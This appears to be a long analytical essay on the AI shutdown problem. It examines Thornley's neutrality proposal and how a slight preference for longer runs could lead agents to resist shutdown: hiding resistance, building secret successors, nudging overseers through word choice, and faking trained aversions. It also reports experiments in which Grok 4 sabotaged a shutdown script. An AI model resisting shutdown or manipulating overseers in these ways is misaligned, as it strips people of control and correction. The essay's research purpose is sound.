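|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip | 3 paperclips | 10% |
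| Resist with many resources | 0 paperclips | 10 paperclips | 90% |
| Resist with few resources | 0 paperclips | 11 paperclips | 10.01% |

Neutrality doesn't rule out resisting here, because resisting is better if shutdown comes late. But the agent won't use many resources to resist, since using few gives it 11 paperclips instead of 10 if shutdown comes late and the same number either way if it comes early. Its feeble attempt raises the chance of a late shutdown by only one hundredth of a percentage point. Thornley concludes that such resistance is very unlikely to succeed.

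This conclusion is less secure if the agent also has a length premium. Averaged over the two lengths, as before, using many resources loses the agent half a paperclip more than using few and gives a further shift of 0.7999. The agent therefore switches to many resources if its premium is above about 0.63, and with a premium of 0.01 it still resists only weakly. But if using many resources lost it a hundredth of a paperclip in the longer trajectory, rather than a whole one, a premium of about 0.006 would be enough to make it switch. A small premium keeps resistance weak only if strong resistance loses the agent noticeably more paperclips than weak resistance.

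### Thornley's theorem for costless resistance

If an agent loses nothing by resisting shutdown, any preference for longer trajectories, however slight, is enough to make it resist. Thornley proves a general version of this in *The Shutdown Problem*, without assuming that the preference can be measured in paperclips.

The theorem concerns what Thornley calls a *shutdown-influencing state*, in which the agent has three options. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, it expects people to press the button with probability *g*. It can try to prevent the pressing, which lowers the probability to *f*, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to *h*. If people press the button, the agent shuts down immediately; otherwise it keeps running. Its choice changes only the probability that the button is pressed, not what happens afterwards in either case. The "unpressed lottery" is what the agent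 expects if nobody presses the button, and the "pressed lottery" is what it expects if somebody does.

The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

- **Option Set Independence:** its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other options it has.
- **Backward Induction:** it predicts what it would choose or get at the next timestep after each action, and uses these predictions to work out what each action offers now.
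- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** it is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it tried to prevent the pressing, tried to cause it or left the button alone.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** if it is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, it doesn't mind when probability moves from one to the other.
- **Transitivity:** if it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
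- **Better Chances:** it prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the unpressed lottery to the pressed one, and will reliably try to get the button pressed if it prefers the pressed lottery. This is true however weak the preference is.

The proof starts from the fact that the agent's earlier action doesn't affect what happens after somebody presses the button. The three possible pressed lotteries therefore differ only in which action the agent took, and by the third and fourth assumptions, the agent is indifferent between them. The same is true of the three unpressed lotteries. By transitivity, if the agent prefers the unpressed lottery to the pressed one after any one action, it does so after all three.

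Better Chances implies that the agent prefers the lower probability *f* of getting the pressed lottery to the higher probability *g*. The agent foresees that trying to prevent the button from being pressed gives the lower probability, so Backward Induction implies that it always tries.

The theorem doesn't imply that the agent's attempt to resist shutdown will work. If the agent can at best reduce the chance that the shutdown button is pressed from 90% to 89.9%, it will do that every time, and people will still shut it down about 90% of the time. But if it has several ways to interfere without giving anything up, the same reasoning leads it to choose the most effective one. The size of the reduction therefore depends on what the agent can do, and small reductions of this kind can add up if it gets many chances.

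The six assumptions don't include completeness, so they allow gaps in the agent's preferences. If the agent has a gap between the two lotteries, as Thornley intends, it prefers neither, and the theorem doesn't predict that it will interfere. In a comment on *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*, an online version of the work, Thornley explains that the aim is for an agent to have no preference between its actions when it can influence only the probability of shutdown. It will then choose at random, so it won't reliably resist.

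### Where the theorem leaves out the costs

The theorem rules out two reasons an agent might have not to resist shutdown. In its set-up, the agent's action has no effect on what it can achieve afterwards, so the agent loses nothing by spending time, energy or computing power on resistance. The theorem also assumes that the agent is indifferent to attempted button manipulation, which rules out a dislike of tampering itself. An agent with that dislike would prefer a trajectory in which it left the button alone to an otherwise identical one in which it tampered.

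Thorstad challenges this assumption with the example of the dog that drops something when asked. Once someone requests shutdown, the request is part of the trajectory, and an agent that cares about human wishes won't be indifferent between complying and ignoring it.

Such an aversion works like an additional cost. If the agent is as averse to tampering as to losing *d* paperclips, it resists only when the shift times the premium exceeds *c* + *d*. The shift can't be more than 1, so a slight aversion is enough to prevent resistance when the premium is slight and fixed. For example, an agent with a premium of 0.01 and an aversion of 0.01 never resists, even when *c* is 0.

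Thorstad adds that a request can also change what an agent believes. If people urgently ask it to stop, that is evidence that continuing could do serious harm, so an agent that wants to avoid harm may then prefer to shut down. This wouldn't change the paperclip-maker's preference, since a request to stop is no evidence that it would make fewer paperclips by continuing. Thorstad accepts that neither argument applies to an agent with no concern for human wishes, but thinks that anyone who expects such agents needs to defend that assumption.

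One of Thornley's two doubts about relying on an aversion to tampering is that it might be too weak. An unusually good opportunity to advance the agent's goal could outweigh an aversion that was strong enough in training. This problem is serious for an ordinary maximiser, whose potential gains may have no limit, but less so for an otherwise neutral agent with a fixed premium of 0.01, which never gains more than 0.01 by resisting. A premium on every extra timestep makes the problem serious again, because an agent that doesn't discount the future can gain enough from a long delay to outweigh any fixed aversion.

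The other doubt, that the agent may learn to avoid only the methods it encountered in training, applies to a slight premium as much as to a large one. If the agent doesn't dislike making a decoy button, for example, *d* is zero for that method, and only the effort involved can deter the agent.

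## What makes resistance costly, and how reliably

The best reason to expect a slight preference for longer trajectories to stay harmless is that resisting shutdown takes work. Suppose the paperclip-maker produces 1,000 paperclips an hour and has a length premium of 0.01 paperclips. If resisting lowers the chance of early shutdown by 0.8, then resisting is worth 0.008 paperclips, which the paperclip-maker produces in about 0.03 seconds. Copying itself to another server would take much longer, so it would do better to keep making paperclips.

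Thornley turns the idea that resistance takes work into a condition called *Resisting Shutdown is Costly* (ReSIC). The condition is true in a situation if, for every available way of resisting shutdown, there is an available way of allowing it such that

- both leave the same trajectory-lengths possible;
- the agent prefers the way of allowing shutdown at one or more of those lengths;
- at every other length, it either prefers the way of allowing shutdown or is indifferent.

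When choosing between only these two options, a neutral agent always allows shutdown. Thornley adds a condition called *Maximality* to cover choices with more options. It requires that the agent never pick an option if it prefers another available one, and that it pick at random among the rest. A neutral agent that meets this condition therefore never resists shutdown when ReSIC is true.

Thornley thinks ReSIC is true in almost all situations, because resisting uses up time, energy or computing power that the agent could have put into its goal. Any such cost, however small, is enough to stop a neutral agent from resisting. It stops an agent with a length premium only if it is greater than the premium times the amount by which resisting would raise the probability of a longer trajectory. A cost of a millionth of a paperclip therefore stops a neutral agent, but it stops an agent with a premium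 of 0.01 only if resisting would raise that probability by less than 0.0001.

### How the cost of effort changes with capability

A faster agent gets more done in each second, so it gives up more for each second it spends on resistance. But it also needs fewer seconds to resist. If the paperclip-maker becomes a thousand times faster at both making paperclips and resisting, it gives up as many paperclips to disable its off-switch as before. An agent gives up less only if it improves more at resisting than at its job.

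An agent is likely to give up little by resisting shutdown when its job has a natural end. Suppose it has to fetch one cup of coffee, and is so capable that diverting a tenth of its computing power to resisting shutdown would lower its chance of success by only one in a million. Resisting then lowers its expected output by a millionth of a cup, so for a shift of 0.8, a premium of just over a millionth of a cup is enough to make it resist. Unlike the paperclip-maker, which can always use more computing power, the coffee-fetcher gives up less by resisting as it becomes more capable.

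Spare time has a similar effect. While the paperclip-maker waits for a delivery of wire, it has little to do except improve its production plans, and resisting shutdown would take time away from that. This loss may be enough to stop a neutral agent from resisting, but a slightly better production plan may be worth less than 0.008 paperclips.

Thornley accepts that ReSIC is sometimes false. In one example, a neutral paperclip-maker builds a factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. No other use of its resources would make more paperclips, so the agent has no reason to build elsewhere. Thornley calls this accidental resistance, because the agent would have left the button alone if the button had been somewhere else. People can guard against this by setting up several ways to shut the agent down, since it is unlikely to block all of them by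 chance.

An agent with a length premium may block the shutdown button on purpose. Suppose building beside the button would yield 0.005 more paperclips than building on top of it. A neutral agent would build beside it, but an agent with a premium of 0.01 would build on top if that lowered the chance of early shutdown by more than 0.5.

Several shutdown mechanisms also help against this agent, because it gains nothing unless it blocks all of them. If blocking each of ten mechanisms means giving up 0.001 paperclips, the agent must give up 0.01 paperclips for a shift worth 0.008, so it doesn't try. With only one mechanism, it would give up 0.001 and resist. But if the same person decides whether to use any of the ten, the agent only has to influence that person.

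### Costs that people can add

People can also make resistance more costly. Thornley suggests making it require more resources, training agents to dislike it, and pledging to act against the interests of agents caught resisting, for example by refusing to trade with them. Thornley argues that even a "weak and patchy" aversion would help, because it would make ReSIC true in more situations.

If the agent has a length premium, gaps in its trained aversion to resisting shutdown matter more than how weak that aversion is. Suppose it has ten ways to resist, each of which takes effort worth 0.001 paperclips and raises the probability of a longer trajectory by 0.8. Training has made it as averse to nine of them as to losing a whole paperclip, but has missed the tenth. A neutral agent uses none of them, because even the tenth takes some effort. An agent with a premium of 0.01 paperclips uses the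 tenth, for a net gain worth 0.007 paperclips (0.8 × 0.01 − 0.001), and would still do so if its aversion to the other nine were doubled.

Greater capability can reduce the effort that resistance takes, but it doesn't in itself weaken an agent's aversion to resisting. However, a more capable agent will think of more ways to resist, including some that its trainers never considered.

With a pledge, by contrast, the agent loses something only if people catch it. The threat of shutdown alone doesn't deter a neutral agent, because it won't give anything up to avoid shutdown. The agent must stand to lose something it values at a given trajectory-length, such as paperclips it could have made with people's help.

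But shutting down the agents that people catch can weaken the pledge. Suppose people catch 10% of the agents that resist and shut down 90% of those early, while all the other agents that resist run for longer. Out of 1,000 agents that resist, 910 run for longer, and people have caught only 10 of those. An agent that considers each length separately will expect only about a 1.1% chance of losing trade if it runs for longer, and if it is shut down early, it has no time left to trade anyway.

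Any loss of trade is still enough to deter a neutral agent. For an agent with a premium of 0.01 that weights the two lengths equally, lowering the chance of early shutdown from 90% to 9% by resisting is worth 0.0081 paperclips. Even if resisting takes no effort, the pledge deters this agent if it would lose more than about 1.5 paperclips from the loss of trade.

That may be easy to arrange while agents depend on people for electricity, materials or customers. A more capable agent may depend on people less and be harder to catch, and both would make a pledge less effective. The agent must also believe that people will keep their word.

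### When surviving would be good news

ReSIC can also be false because of what an agent would learn by surviving, as with the agent that takes survival as evidence of its power. If that agent weights the two trajectory lengths equally, it resists shutdown, but only weakly.

Thornley gives further reasons not to worry much about such cases. An agent that allows shutdown and is still running later also learns something good, that people seem willing to let it pursue its goal. Thornley expects agents to be less certain about people than about their own power, so this news should usually matter more than news about their power. As agents come to know more about both, they won't learn much from either kind of news, but resisting will still use up resources.

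For a neutral agent, learning more makes resistance less attractive. The effect on an agent with a length premium is mixed. While the agent is unsure of its power, surviving after weak resistance would suggest that it is more powerful than surviving after strong resistance would, so only a large premium makes it choose strong resistance.

Once the agent knows how powerful it is, only the extra effort counts against strong resistance. If it loses little by making that effort, a premium of 0.01 may be enough. The agent will also choose strong resistance over allowing shutdown if it loses little enough by making the total effort.

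### When hiding is worth the price

Thornley expects that when neutral agents do resist shutdown on purpose, they will give up little to do so and won't hide it, because hiding usually means giving something up. People can then notice the attempt, shut the agent down and retrain it.

Thornley's example is a money-making agent waiting for the result of a coin toss. If the result is bad, it will run for the longer time but earn nothing extra. If the result is good, it can earn another $3 in the longer run, but people will probably shut it down first. Beforehand, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the result is good.

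Even a neutral agent has a reason to build the robot. The robot makes the longer run more likely after a good result, so the agent earns the $3 in a larger share of longer runs. This raises the agent's average earnings in the longer run from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves its earnings in the shorter run unchanged. Soares and colleagues called this kind of behaviour "managing the news".

But an agent that weights the two lengths equally will build the robot only if it costs less than about 42 cents. Thornley also compares building it secretly for $1 with building it openly for 50 cents. Each option carries some risk that people shut the agent down immediately, before it earns anything.

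| Robot | Chance of immediate shutdown | Earnings if shutdown comes at timestep 3 | Average earnings if shutdown comes at timestep 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 1% | $1.00 | $2.33 |
| Open | 99% | $1.50 | $2.83 |

At these prices, the agent would do better to build neither. If it had to choose, a neutral agent would build the open robot, which leaves it 50 cents better off at timesteps 3 and 4 and no worse off if people shut it down immediately. It would do this even though people would then almost certainly shut it down.

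Suppose the agent also has a premium for avoiding immediate shutdown. Hiding the robot costs the agent about 33 cents, averaged over the three possible shutdown times, and lowers the chance of immediate shutdown by 0.98. So the agent chooses the hidden robot if its premium exceeds about 34 cents. With a premium of one cent, it chooses the open robot, as Thornley predicts. But if hiding the robot added only one cent to the price, a premium of 0.7 cents would be enough for the agent to hide it.

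More generally, an agent with a length premium will hide what it is doing when

fall in the chance of early shutdown from hiding × premium > cost of hiding.

The value of hiding to the agent depends on how people respond to open resistance. Hiding is worth nearly the whole premium if they would shut down almost every agent they saw resisting, and about half the premium if they would let half of those agents continue. Strict oversight therefore gives an agent with a slight preference more reason to hide, although it also lets people stop an agent that resists openly.

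Hiding may also take little effort, since a software agent might only have to leave a line out of a report. That could take less effort than including the line, in which case a neutral agent might leave it out too.

A reader of *The Shutdown Problem* described a case where secrecy helps a neutral agent even if it takes more effort. A paperclip-maker builds a successor that will go on making paperclips after the original shuts down. If people find out, they will fight the successor, whether or not they also shut down the original. So the original can expect more paperclips if it keeps the successor secret, even if it keeps running itself.

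Thornley replied that if the agent builds the successor openly and people don't shut it down, this suggests people are more cooperative than the agent had thought. The reader answered that people would so rarely let such an agent carry on that it's unclear what their reason would be. If the reader is right, Thornley can't count on neutral agents to resist openly, and a length premium would give them another reason for secrecy.

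Thornley also points out that the easiest way for a neutral agent to make new agents is to copy itself, and that its copies will be neutral too. By the same reasoning, an agent with a slight preference for longer trajectories will pass that preference on to its copies.

### An aversion to manipulation itself

An aversion to manipulating shutdown could stop an agent from resisting even when it has time and computing power to spare. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent has no such aversion, but Thorstad thinks agents that care about human wishes may already have one.

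Thorstad thinks trainers need to instil this aversion only if agents would otherwise be willing to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. Thornley argues that it's hard to make agents always do what people want, but an agent that sometimes doesn't can still care a good deal about people, just as Thorstad's dog sometimes disobeys but won't eat its owner.

Thorstad also expects agents to apply what they have learned to new situations. This is a reply to a model by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, in which an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. In that model, we can't predict from training how an agent will act in states it hasn't encountered. Thorstad objects that current systems learn general concepts such as theft, so a system that won't steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either. If they learn a general concept of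 resisting shutdown, their aversion to it may cover many methods of resistance that never came up in training.

The experiments by Schlatter and colleagues give this some support. When the instruction to comply with shutdown said that Grok 4 should do so even if this interfered with its task, it avoided the shutdown script in 67% of runs, down only slightly from 72%. When the instruction said that shutting down took priority over every other instruction, this fell to 2%. The team at DeepMind also told three leading models that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them, and none of them resisted. If these models had any preference for running longer, a clear request with a reason was enough to outweigh it. But the shutdown in these experiments was easy to recognise, so they don't show how models would treat less obvious ways of influencing shutdown.

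Thornley argues that a reliable aversion is hard to train because what counts as manipulation depends on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent that tells its user "I'm nearly finished" may be giving useful information or trying to put off shutdown. Penalising every such remark would make the agent less useful, but allowing them all would leave it a way to resist.

*The Shutdown Problem* describes other ways the training could go wrong. The agent might pretend to be averse to manipulation to keep its trainers from making it truly averse. It might leave the button alone only because it wrongly believes tampering doesn't work, and start tampering once it learns the truth. Or it might treat the aversion as an obstacle to overcome, as some people treat a fear of heights.

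Some of these problems are less serious if the agent has only a slight, fixed premium for a longer run. It gains at most 0.01 paperclips by pretending, so it will pretend only if that takes almost no effort. Likewise, someone who is afraid of heights and only slightly prefers the view from the top floor won't take a course to overcome the fear. But if only a false belief keeps the agent from tampering with the button, a slight premium may make it tamper once it learns the truth.

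A trained attitude may still not match what the trainers wanted. Thornley imagines an agent that has learned an impulse to repair its shutdown button when it breaks. The repair requires connecting ten wires, but a fake repair that connects only nine also satisfies the impulse. An agent that wants to make as much money as possible has a strong incentive to leave the button broken, because a working button makes early shutdown more likely. If the fake repair takes as much work as the real one, a neutral agent has no reason to prefer it, but an agent with even a slight preference for running longer will choose it every time.

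## Influence over shutdown that costs the agent nothing

An agent will seldom get to repair its own shutdown button, but it may write thousands of sentences to the people who can press it. A reader of *The Shutdown Problem* asked about a highly persuasive model that could choose between two equally useful ways to finish a sentence. The reader was mainly worried that, if such choices kept arising, the model could end up manipulating its users into leaving it on without ever making extra effort to do so.

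Thornley hopes that people can arrange things so that resisting shutdown always costs an agent at least a little, but concedes that this might not always be possible. In those cases, Thornley argues, an agent satisfying POST still picks at random, so it won't reliably delay shutdown even over many choices.

### Four hundred free choices

Suppose an agent faces 400 such choices during a job. Each is between two wordings that are equally good for the task, but one lowers the chance of early shutdown by 0.1 percentage points and the other raises it by 0.1. Assume for now that the shifts are additive.

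If the agent flips a fair coin each time, the average total shift is zero. The standard deviation is 0.1 × √400 = 2 points, so a chance of early shutdown that starts at 70% will end between about 66% and 74% in 95% of cases. An agent that breaks ties in favor of longer trajectories picks the first wording all 400 times, and the chance falls by 40 points, from 70% to 30%.

The strength of the preference doesn't affect the agent's choices here. An agent with a premium of 0.01 paperclips gains only 0.004 paperclips' worth from all 400 choices together. With a premium of a billionth of a paperclip, it would gain far less but still make the same 400 choices.

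Thornley's reply therefore depends on the agent having no preference at all about length. It also depends on the coin being fair, which the behavioural definition of a lack of preference doesn't guarantee.

| How often the agent picks the delaying wording | Average fall in the chance of early shutdown | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 2.0 points |
| 55% | 4 points | 2.0 points |
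| 75% | 20 points | 1.7 points |
| 100% | 40 points | 0 points |

Over 400 choices, a 55% tilt has little effect. But the effect grows in proportion to the number of choices, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. Over 4,000 choices of the same size, the 55% agent lowers the chance of shutdown by 40 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.

Picking at random fully protects people only if the agent's ways of hastening shutdown without sacrificing anything are as common and as effective as its ways of delaying it. Otherwise, the average effect may not be zero. In the reader's example, one wording makes the user more reluctant to press the button, and the other may leave the user's attitude unchanged. Over 400 such choices, an agent picking at random uses the first wording about 200 times and lowers the chance of early shutdown by about 20 percentage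 points. An agent with a slight preference for longer trajectories uses it every time and lowers the chance by about 40 points. Ways of delaying shutdown may well be more common, since an agent trained to be pleasant and helpful will probably have more reassuring sentences to choose from than off-putting ones.

Some imperfections in training still leave the agent choosing at random with equal odds. If the agent has an unlimited gap between trajectories of different lengths, it keeps choosing at random however large the premium on the longer one. If the gap is limited, the agent still picks between the wordings at random when running longer would make only a few more paperclips, but it may pick the delaying wording every time when running longer would make 1,000 more. Tests on small jobs, where the agent chooses at random, would not reveal this.

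### How often two wordings really tie

The 40-point fall also requires the two wordings to be equally or almost equally useful. Picking the delaying wording instead of the hastening one lowers the chance of early shutdown by 0.2 points, which is worth 0.00002 paperclips to an agent with a premium of 0.01. If the hastening wording is better for the task by more than that, the agent will use it.

Suppose the difference in usefulness between the wordings is equally likely to be any amount up to 0.01 paperclips in either direction. The premium then changes about one in a thousand of the agent's choices. Over 400 choices, it lowers the chance of early shutdown by less than a tenth of a percentage point on average. An agent that uses length purely as a tie-breaker would have even less effect, because exact ties would almost never happen.

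Predicting which wording will make the user more reluctant to shut it down may also take the agent some effort. The paperclip-maker that produces 1,000 paperclips an hour makes 0.00002 of one in about 70 millionths of a second. If it needs longer than that to predict the user's reaction, it does better to write the first sentence it thinks of.

These are good reasons to doubt that every sentence gives an agent a chance to influence shutdown without sacrificing its other goals, but they don't apply to every agent. Many goals can be served equally well by different wordings. An agent whose only goal is to get a flight booked gains nothing by choosing one polite phrase over another once the booking is certain, so most of its possible wordings are equally good.

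A language model already scores every possible next word, so if training has slightly raised the scores of words that tend to keep users from ending a session, using those words takes no extra computation. The model could then delay shutdown without representing that it was doing so. Whether this is a preference depends partly on the definition. Under a behavioural definition, it is one if the model picks the delaying wording every time.

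People could try to break the ties by slightly penalising the wording that delays shutdown. Any penalty is enough to deter a neutral agent, and 0.00002 paperclips per choice is enough for an agent with a premium of 0.01. In this respect, small nudges are easier to deter than one large act of resistance, because the agent gains little from each. But people have to know which wording to penalise. A penalty on every word, for example, falls equally on two sentences of the same length and leaves the tie in place.

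### Flipping the coin once

So far, we have assumed that the coin flips are independent. The reader mentioned earlier was objecting to this assumption when describing an agent that picks its trajectory length at random and then fiercely resists interference. The reader compared two training environments to explain the objection.

In the first environment, the agent names a number *k*, waits *k* steps, then plays a game unrelated to *k*. Knowing *k* in advance doesn't help it, and a reward that falls when the agent repeats itself teaches it to pick *k* at random, as Thornley intends. In the second, the agent works on complicated plans and must decide at step *N* whether to stop or continue for ten more steps. The best actions before step *N* depend on that decision, so the agent gets more reward by flipping a coin at the start and planning for the result than by waiting until step *N* to flip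 it.

Thornley agreed and suggested that something like Good's theorem applies. The statistician I. J. Good proved, roughly, that a decision-maker should never expect to do worse by getting free information before choosing. An agent that settles the length of its trajectory early has free information about its own future.

In the example of the 400 choices, an agent like this might flip one coin to decide between delaying and hastening shutdown, then choose its wordings accordingly. If the chance of early shutdown starts at 50%, it ends at either 10% or 90%. The average shift is still zero, so testers who only average over many runs will find nothing wrong. But in half its runs, the agent delays shutdown as effectively as one that always prefers to run longer.

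Even a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of choices raises the standard deviation of the total shift from 2 points to about 13. A language model that keeps the same tone throughout a conversation could easily have correlated choices.

A slight preference for longer trajectories makes early planning more dangerous. Suppose an agent can plan for a short run that yields 20 paperclips, or for a longer run in which it first builds a machine that produces 20 paperclips at the end. The plans yield the same number of paperclips, so the agent always picks the longer one. Once it has started, it would lose all 20 paperclips if it were shut down early. If it defends its plan, it may give up many paperclips to avoid shutdown, even though it gave up none to choose the longer plan. An agent that chose between the plans at random would be in this position only half the time.

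Thornley thinks trainers could spot this pattern in the network's final layer and suggests a way to train against it. Trainers would ask the agent whether to delay shutdown by ten timesteps, then adjust the network directly so that the final-layer units for "yes" and "no" become equally active.

This would correct both a slight tilt and an early plan, at least for choices that trainers can label. It is harder to apply to ordinary sentences, because no single unit stands for "make the user more reluctant", and a model may give its next word a probability near one only because the grammar requires that word. Trainers would first have to find pairs of sentences that differ in their effect on shutdown and in little else. If they could do that reliably, they could also directly penalise the sentence that delays shutdown.

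### Resistance as a side effect

An agent can also make itself harder to shut down as a side effect of pursuing other goals, as when the paperclip-maker's factory covers the shutdown button. Thornley is optimistic about such cases because misaligned agents are hard to control mainly when they work against people's efforts to control them. An agent that has blocked one shutdown button by accident won't try to block others.

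A slight preference removes this reassurance when the agent has several equally good ways to do its job. Suppose a paperclip-maker is building five factories, one in each of five towns. Each town has ten equally convenient sites, one of them on top of a shutdown button, and any one of the five buttons will shut the agent down. A neutral agent that picks each site at random blocks all five buttons about once in 100,000 times. An agent with any preference for running longer blocks all five every time, because doing so sacrifices nothing. Having several buttons protects very well against accidents, but it stops a slight preference only if blocking some of them is impossible or would interfere with the agent's job.

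Ryan Greenblatt, the reader who proposed the case of the secret successor, doubts that "incidental" describes many side effects well. He expects that avoiding shutdown will often come from tricking people, manipulating them or hiding things from them, and that an agent will often have other reasons to do these things. In the successor case, the agent has another reason to hide the successor because people who find out about it will fight it, even if they leave the original agent running.

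Suppose that keeping the successor secret costs the original one paperclip, and that the two agents' combined output before the original shuts down is as follows:

| How the agent builds the successor | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly | 4 | 20 |
| Openly, and people fight it | 5 | 10 |
| Openly, and people leave it alone | 5 | 21 |

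If people would fight the successor, a neutral agent, which weights the two times equally, builds it secretly because that averages 12 paperclips instead of 7.5. It chooses secrecy without any length premium, and adding a slight one doesn't change its choice. If people would leave the successor alone, the neutral agent builds it openly, because that is better by one paperclip at either time. A premium of 0.01 is too small to change this.

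The slight preference matters if building the successor in secret doesn't hinder the agent's goal, and people would leave the successor alone but still shut down the original. The neutral agent then has no reason to prefer building openly or in secret, so it picks at random. An agent with a slight preference always builds in secret. The preference therefore leads the agent to use secrecy even when it only keeps the agent running, as well as when it helps the agent's goal.

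Greenblatt meant the successor as a worst case, to show that the guarantee can fail, and didn't claim that its details were realistic. Greenblatt also considered a possible fix, in which people commit to leaving the agent and its successor alone in a small, random fraction of cases, whatever they see the agent do. An agent that builds a successor openly and is still running would then conclude that it is probably in one of those cases, where nobody fights the successor.

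For example, suppose people make this commitment in one case in 1,000, and in the other cases fail to shut down an agent that builds openly just once in 100,000 times. An agent that builds openly and keeps running can then be about 99% sure that people made the commitment in its case. A neutral agent considers what happens if it keeps running and doesn't care how unlikely that is, so secrecy is pointless for it.

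An agent with a length premium does care whether it is shut down early. Building the successor openly still leads to early shutdown about 99.9% of the time. If secrecy would reduce this to 10%, it is worth about 0.009 paperclips to an agent with a premium of 0.01, so the agent hides the successor whenever it would lose fewer paperclips than that by hiding it. The repair therefore works only for agents that are neutral about trajectory length, or very nearly so. Greenblatt was also sceptical of the repair, because people who could make an agent care so much about such unlikely cases could use that ability to make it safe more simply.

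Thornley argues separately that if training produces an agent that doesn't care what happens after its own shutdown, that agent has little reason to build helpers that resist shutdown. Such helpers would behave differently from obedient ones only once people wanted to turn everything off, and by then the agent would expect to be shut down soon itself.

This argument also relies on neutrality. Helpers that resist shutdown might protect the agent that built them, for instance by keeping its server running. If they are no harder to build than obedient ones, an agent with a slight preference for running longer will always build them. It will then no longer expect to be shut down soon after people want to shut it down, and that expectation was Thornley's reason for thinking that the choice of helper hardly matters to the agent.

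An agent also loses nothing by resisting shutdown if another agent fully compensates it for doing so. A reader suggested that two agents might compensate each other in this way. Thornley thought this could happen even with neutral agents if they have similar goals, since each then benefits from the other's continued work. But he replied that if a neutral agent A offers to compensate agent B, A won't give up anything to hide the offer, so people can notice it and shut A down, after which B has no reason to resist. If A has a length premium, it will hide the offer when doing so requires a small enough sacrifice. If B has a length premium, it will always accept an offer that exactly covers its losses, whereas a neutral B might accept or refuse.

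### Whether small nudges add up

In the example of the 400 choices, each nudge kept its full effect, but people forget things, change their minds and get information from elsewhere. If 99% of the accumulated effect survives from one choice to the next, an agent that always picks the delaying wording lowers the chance of early shutdown by about 10 points instead of 40. If only 90% survives, the reduction is never more than 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 point, however many sentences the agent writes.

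It is uncertain how much of their effect nudges keep when they are repeated. *Risks from AI persuasion* calls the evidence for existing persuasion methods mixed, with no clear examples of an easy way to influence people on a large scale. It also gives an evolutionary reason to expect that short exchanges with someone we don't trust won't easily change how we act on important matters.

If 400 nudges together moved an overseer by only 1 point, each would contribute 0.0025 points on average, one fortieth of the figure in the example. A slight preference for longer trajectories would still determine every choice, but those choices would hardly affect shutdown.

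But *Risks from AI persuasion* also argues that a lack of personal interaction time limits existing persuasion methods, and that friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than those methods do. AI systems could therefore have a large effect by spending a lot of time with people, even if they aren't unusually persuasive. An agent would have that much time with an overseer who works with it every day.

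An agent could also argue openly for staying on. If an argument lowered the chance of early shutdown by 20 percentage points, it would be worth 0.002 paperclips to an agent with a premium of 0.01. The paperclip-maker would produce that much in less than a hundredth of a second, so it wouldn't interrupt its work to start a conversation. But if its overseer has already asked whether to let it continue, it has to write an answer, and a persuasive one may take no more effort than a neutral one. People can at least see an open argument in the transcript and take into account that the agent has a stake in the outcome.

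Some experimental results suggest that changes of wording alone might do little. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Companion Piece* relays a summary of experiments in which tailoring a message to the individual added only 0.4 percentage points on average to its effect. Two versions of GPT-4o with different later training were 3.5 points apart, and the density of information in a message also mattered. Two sentences that are equally useful for a task will often contain the same information, so an agent that tries to influence shutdown without doing its task less well usually has to rely on tone or emphasis. Mowshowitz suspects that the tailoring methods were immature. If so, later models may gain more from tailoring.

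Experiments on persuasion are an imperfect guide to an overseer's decision to shut a system down, and they could overstate or understate an agent's influence on that decision. An overseer may know about an agent's work mainly from the agent's own reports, so an agent that describes an error as "a small formatting issue" may have considerable influence. A user with a deadline usually wants the agent to keep working and may need little encouragement to leave it on.

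Almost everything an agent writes about its work could affect whether people let it continue. But an overseer may be able to check the agent's reports by consulting logs, written rules and colleagues.

An average shift in opinion is also a poor guide to any particular decision. If an agent has just deleted a customer's database, its overseer will probably shut it down whatever its last few messages were like. A small nudge matters when the overseer is nearly undecided, and it could also matter across many copies of the same agent. If 10,000 copies each have a different overseer and each lowers the chance of early shutdown by 1 percentage point, about 100 more of them will keep running, though no single overseer would see anything unusual.

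People can avoid some of this influence by taking the shutdown decision out of the conversation. If a timer shuts the agent down after eight hours, friendly wording won't affect the timer, but it may still affect whoever has the authority to extend it.

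## What training leaves behind and what models will pay

When an agent can delay shutdown without giving anything up, the outcome depends on whether it chooses at random or favours longer trajectories. Thornley and colleagues designed DReST to remove that bias.

### How DReST works

The agent goes through the same environment many times. In each run it can choose a shorter or a longer trajectory, and the more often it has already chosen a length, the less reward it gets for choosing it again. It can't remember earlier runs or tell one run from another, so it can't learn to alternate between the two lengths. It can vary its choices only by making them at random.

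The first experiments took place in *gridworlds*, small grids of squares in which an agent moves around and collects coins. For a coin of value *c*, the agent's reward is

λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here *m* is the most the agent could collect at the length it has chosen. Dividing by *m* keeps the reward from being larger for longer runs just because they offer more coins. *N* is the number of times the agent has already chosen that length in this series of runs, *i* is the current run's number in the series, *k* is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the agent had split its choices evenly, it would have chosen each length (*i* − 1)/*k* times before the current run. Its reward is smaller for a length it has chosen more often than that and larger for one it has chosen less often.

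Thornley and colleagues set λ to 0.9. Suppose the agent can choose between two trajectory lengths and picks the longer one in its first run. In the second run, its reward is multiplied by 0.95 if it picks the longer length again and by 1.05 if it picks the shorter one. If it has picked the longer length in eight of its first ten runs, the multipliers for the eleventh run are 0.73 for the longer length and 1.37 for the shorter.

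This pressure weakens as the agent approaches an even split. If it picks the longer length 55% of the time, by the 33rd run choosing that length earns about 29% less reward on average than choosing the shorter one. At 51%, the difference is only about 6.5%, which can easily be obscured by random variation. DReST should therefore correct a large imbalance much faster than a slight one.

### How close the trained agents came to neutrality

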